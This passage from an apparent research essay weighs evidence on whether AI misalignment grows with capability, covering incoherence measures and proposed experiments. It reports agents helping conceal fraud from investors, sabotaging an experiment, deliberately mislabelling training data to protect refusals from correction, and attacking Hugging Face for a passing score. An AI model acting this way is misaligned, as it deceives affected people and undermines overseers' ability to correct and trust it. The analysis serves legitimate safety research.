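If a behavior has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring on each attempt, the chance that it occurs at least once is about 10% over 10,000 attempts but more than 99.9% over a million. One rewarded attempt won't necessarily change a model much. Still, a repair that lasts through a short training run may not last through a long one, so researchers should test it at several lengths.

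### Missing the harm or going ahead anyway

The sceptic in the 2024 forum thread thought agents mainly failed to foresee harm, a problem that should shrink as models become more capable. There is no such reason to expect improvement when models notice a harm and go ahead anyway. Lynch and colleagues found both kinds of failure in 2026. Models that helped users do something wrong had generally not detected the harm, while those that acted against the people they worked for had usually identified a real problem and then responded to it in an unauthorised way.

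In one scenario, the founder of a failing company has moved $35,000 to his own account. An agent built on GPT-5.5 sent misleading notices to 11 investors, drafted a reply that left out the transfer, and removed the transfer from a file. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In other runs, the same model spotted the fraud and refused to send the notices, or warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. A single transcript is therefore weak evidence of what a model can or can't recognise.

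Li and colleagues measured recognition by showing each model its own violations afterwards and asking it to judge them. The share that a model called unethical ranged from 61% to 96%, and was not closely related to capability across companies. Two model families in their results include more than one size. The last column of this table multiplies the violation rate by the share recognised.

| Model | Runs with a violation | Violations later judged unethical | Recognised violations as a share of all runs |
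|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 23 of 80 | 14 (61%) | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29 of 80 | 26 (90%) | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 35 of 80 | 25 (71%) | 31% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 23 of 80 | 22 (96%) | 27.5% |

In both families, the larger model recognised more of its own violations, but that may only mean larger models are better judges. The last column is more informative, and it moves in opposite directions in the two families. Researchers could improve on this by asking a model about the rule before it starts the task, or by looking for recognition in the reasoning it writes along the way.

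### Whether failures serve a goal

A system that fails in a different way each time could be dangerous, but it would not fit Soares's picture of one that competently pursues the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, borrowed a standard piece of statistics to measure the difference:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 20. A model that always answers 25 has a squared bias of 25 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 15 half the time and 25 the other half has the same total error, but it is right on average and has a variance of 25, so its incoherence is 1.

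Hägele and colleagues usually ran each question at least 30 times, on tests of scientific knowledge, coding and attitudes related to AI risk. Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models were all more incoherent on questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. The researchers expect failures on hard tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

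In another experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. This offers limited reassurance about Soares's fear, because every training example showed the correct objective. He worries about training examples that fit several goals, and the experiment didn't include any.

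*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the technical meaning of incoherence is uninteresting and that the Hot Mess paper switches between it and the everyday meaning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion. For instance, harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could cause both the longer reasoning and the greater incoherence. Hägele and colleagues partly answer this by comparing attempts at the same question, where the longer ones were still more incoherent. But a model may reason for longer because it is already unsure. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

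The biggest problem here is that different actions can serve the same goal. In the sabotage scenario that Lynch and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with an experiment in 19 of 20 runs. It edited settings, replaced data with zeros, rewrote code or openly placed a hold. Comparing the actions would show variety, even though nearly all of them blocked the same experiment.

A better approach is to change what a failure would achieve and see whether the failure rate changes. Lynch and colleagues did this with models labelling transcripts in which an AI refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When told that the opposite label would be penalised, it did so 3.3% of the time. Random mistakes would not depend on the stated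 consequences.

In these cases, the model was apparently trying to protect refusals it considered right. This complicates both readings, because a concern that developers might welcome in conversation carried over to a new task, but honesty did not. Models from other companies mislabelled far less often, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about issues Claude models tend to care about. A fair comparison would need cases chosen for each model.

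The 2026 evidence therefore doesn't show a simple trend towards either scatter or consistent goals. The systems that Hägele and colleagues tested are also much less capable than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which pursued a passing score for days. The attack isn't quite a counterexample, since Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate where the training objective is wrong. One objection in the forum discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* is that a system good enough at achieving outcomes is dangerous either way. That is true, but the test still helps to show whether the danger is the one Soares describes.

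### Matched training

The most direct test of the weak claim would be to train a model on a skill and a restraint in one setting, with equal effort, and then compare how well each carries over to another setting. Plaut's method comes close. He built the safety and helpfulness data from the same tasks and used the same kind of training for both. But he tested the models on other tasks from the same benchmark, so his results are weak evidence about what would happen in a new setting.

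Equal effort is hard to define because pre-training gives a model a long head start on most skills, and perhaps on some moral rules. Researchers could reduce this problem by inventing both the skill and the rule. For example, they could use conversation to teach a model an artificial file format and an artificial rule about which files it must never open, then give it tools. If the model used the format correctly but opened the forbidden files, that would support the weak claim, and a shortage of safety data couldn't easily explain the result. If the format and the rule transferred equally well, that would suggest the original gap came mainly from unequal training.

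### Results that would settle little

More perfect scores on familiar tests would do little to tell the two readings apart. Under either reading, a developer that knows a test can train a model to pass it, and a small test can miss many failures. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs of ODCV-Bench, which is impressive compared with the other models. But the benchmark has only 40 scenarios, and Li and colleagues calculate that the result is compatible with failures in up to 8.8% of such scenarios.

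A bare report that another agent had broken into something would also do little to distinguish the two readings. Companies run so many agents that both readings predict some will do something alarming. The attack on Hugging Face was informative because investigators could examine what the agents wanted, what they recognised and what their training had rewarded.

Finding another jailbreak, or another instruction that makes agents safer, would do little to tell the two readings apart, because both allow for models whose behavior depends heavily on how someone words a request.

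### Testing the strong claim before a turn

Most of the seven tests address only the weak claim. Tests that use a new tool, a held-out scenario or matched training can show that safety failed to generalize, but not that growing capability destroyed it.

The best early test of the strong claim is further reinforcement learning on a model that already behaves reliably well in a given setting. Developers would have to train it on tasks it can solve honestly, penalize cheating, and keep retesting it in the original setting as its abilities grow. If it starts to misbehave there, and the rewards can't explain why, the result would look like a mild version of what Soares predicts. Even a developer would find these conditions hard to meet at full scale, given OpenAI's trouble keeping every training task solvable.

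A second version would take up Byrnes's question of what happens when an AI learns without close supervision. Researchers could let an agent build up notes and methods over weeks of work, with its weights unchanged, and compare its restraint at the beginning and the end. They would have to check that any change was not simply due to the notes crowding the original instructions out of the agent's context.

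Two of the other measurements would add some evidence. If more capable models needed ever more safety data to behave well in the same settings, greater capability might be making them harder to align. If their failures also served the same unintended goal across unrelated settings, they would be starting to resemble the agents in Soares's argument. Neither result would be enough by itself, because poorer data could cause the first and a flawed reward could cause the second.

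These tests are much better at supporting the strong claim than at refuting it. The earlier example gave the claim a probability of 29.7%. A clean experiment might find capability eroding safety with a probability of 0.25 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. (These figures are invented too.) Finding the erosion would then raise the claim's probability to about 68%. Finding none would lower it only to 25%, because a sudden turn might give no warning. Repeating the experiment on the same model would add little after that, so researchers would learn more by running it on each more capable generation.
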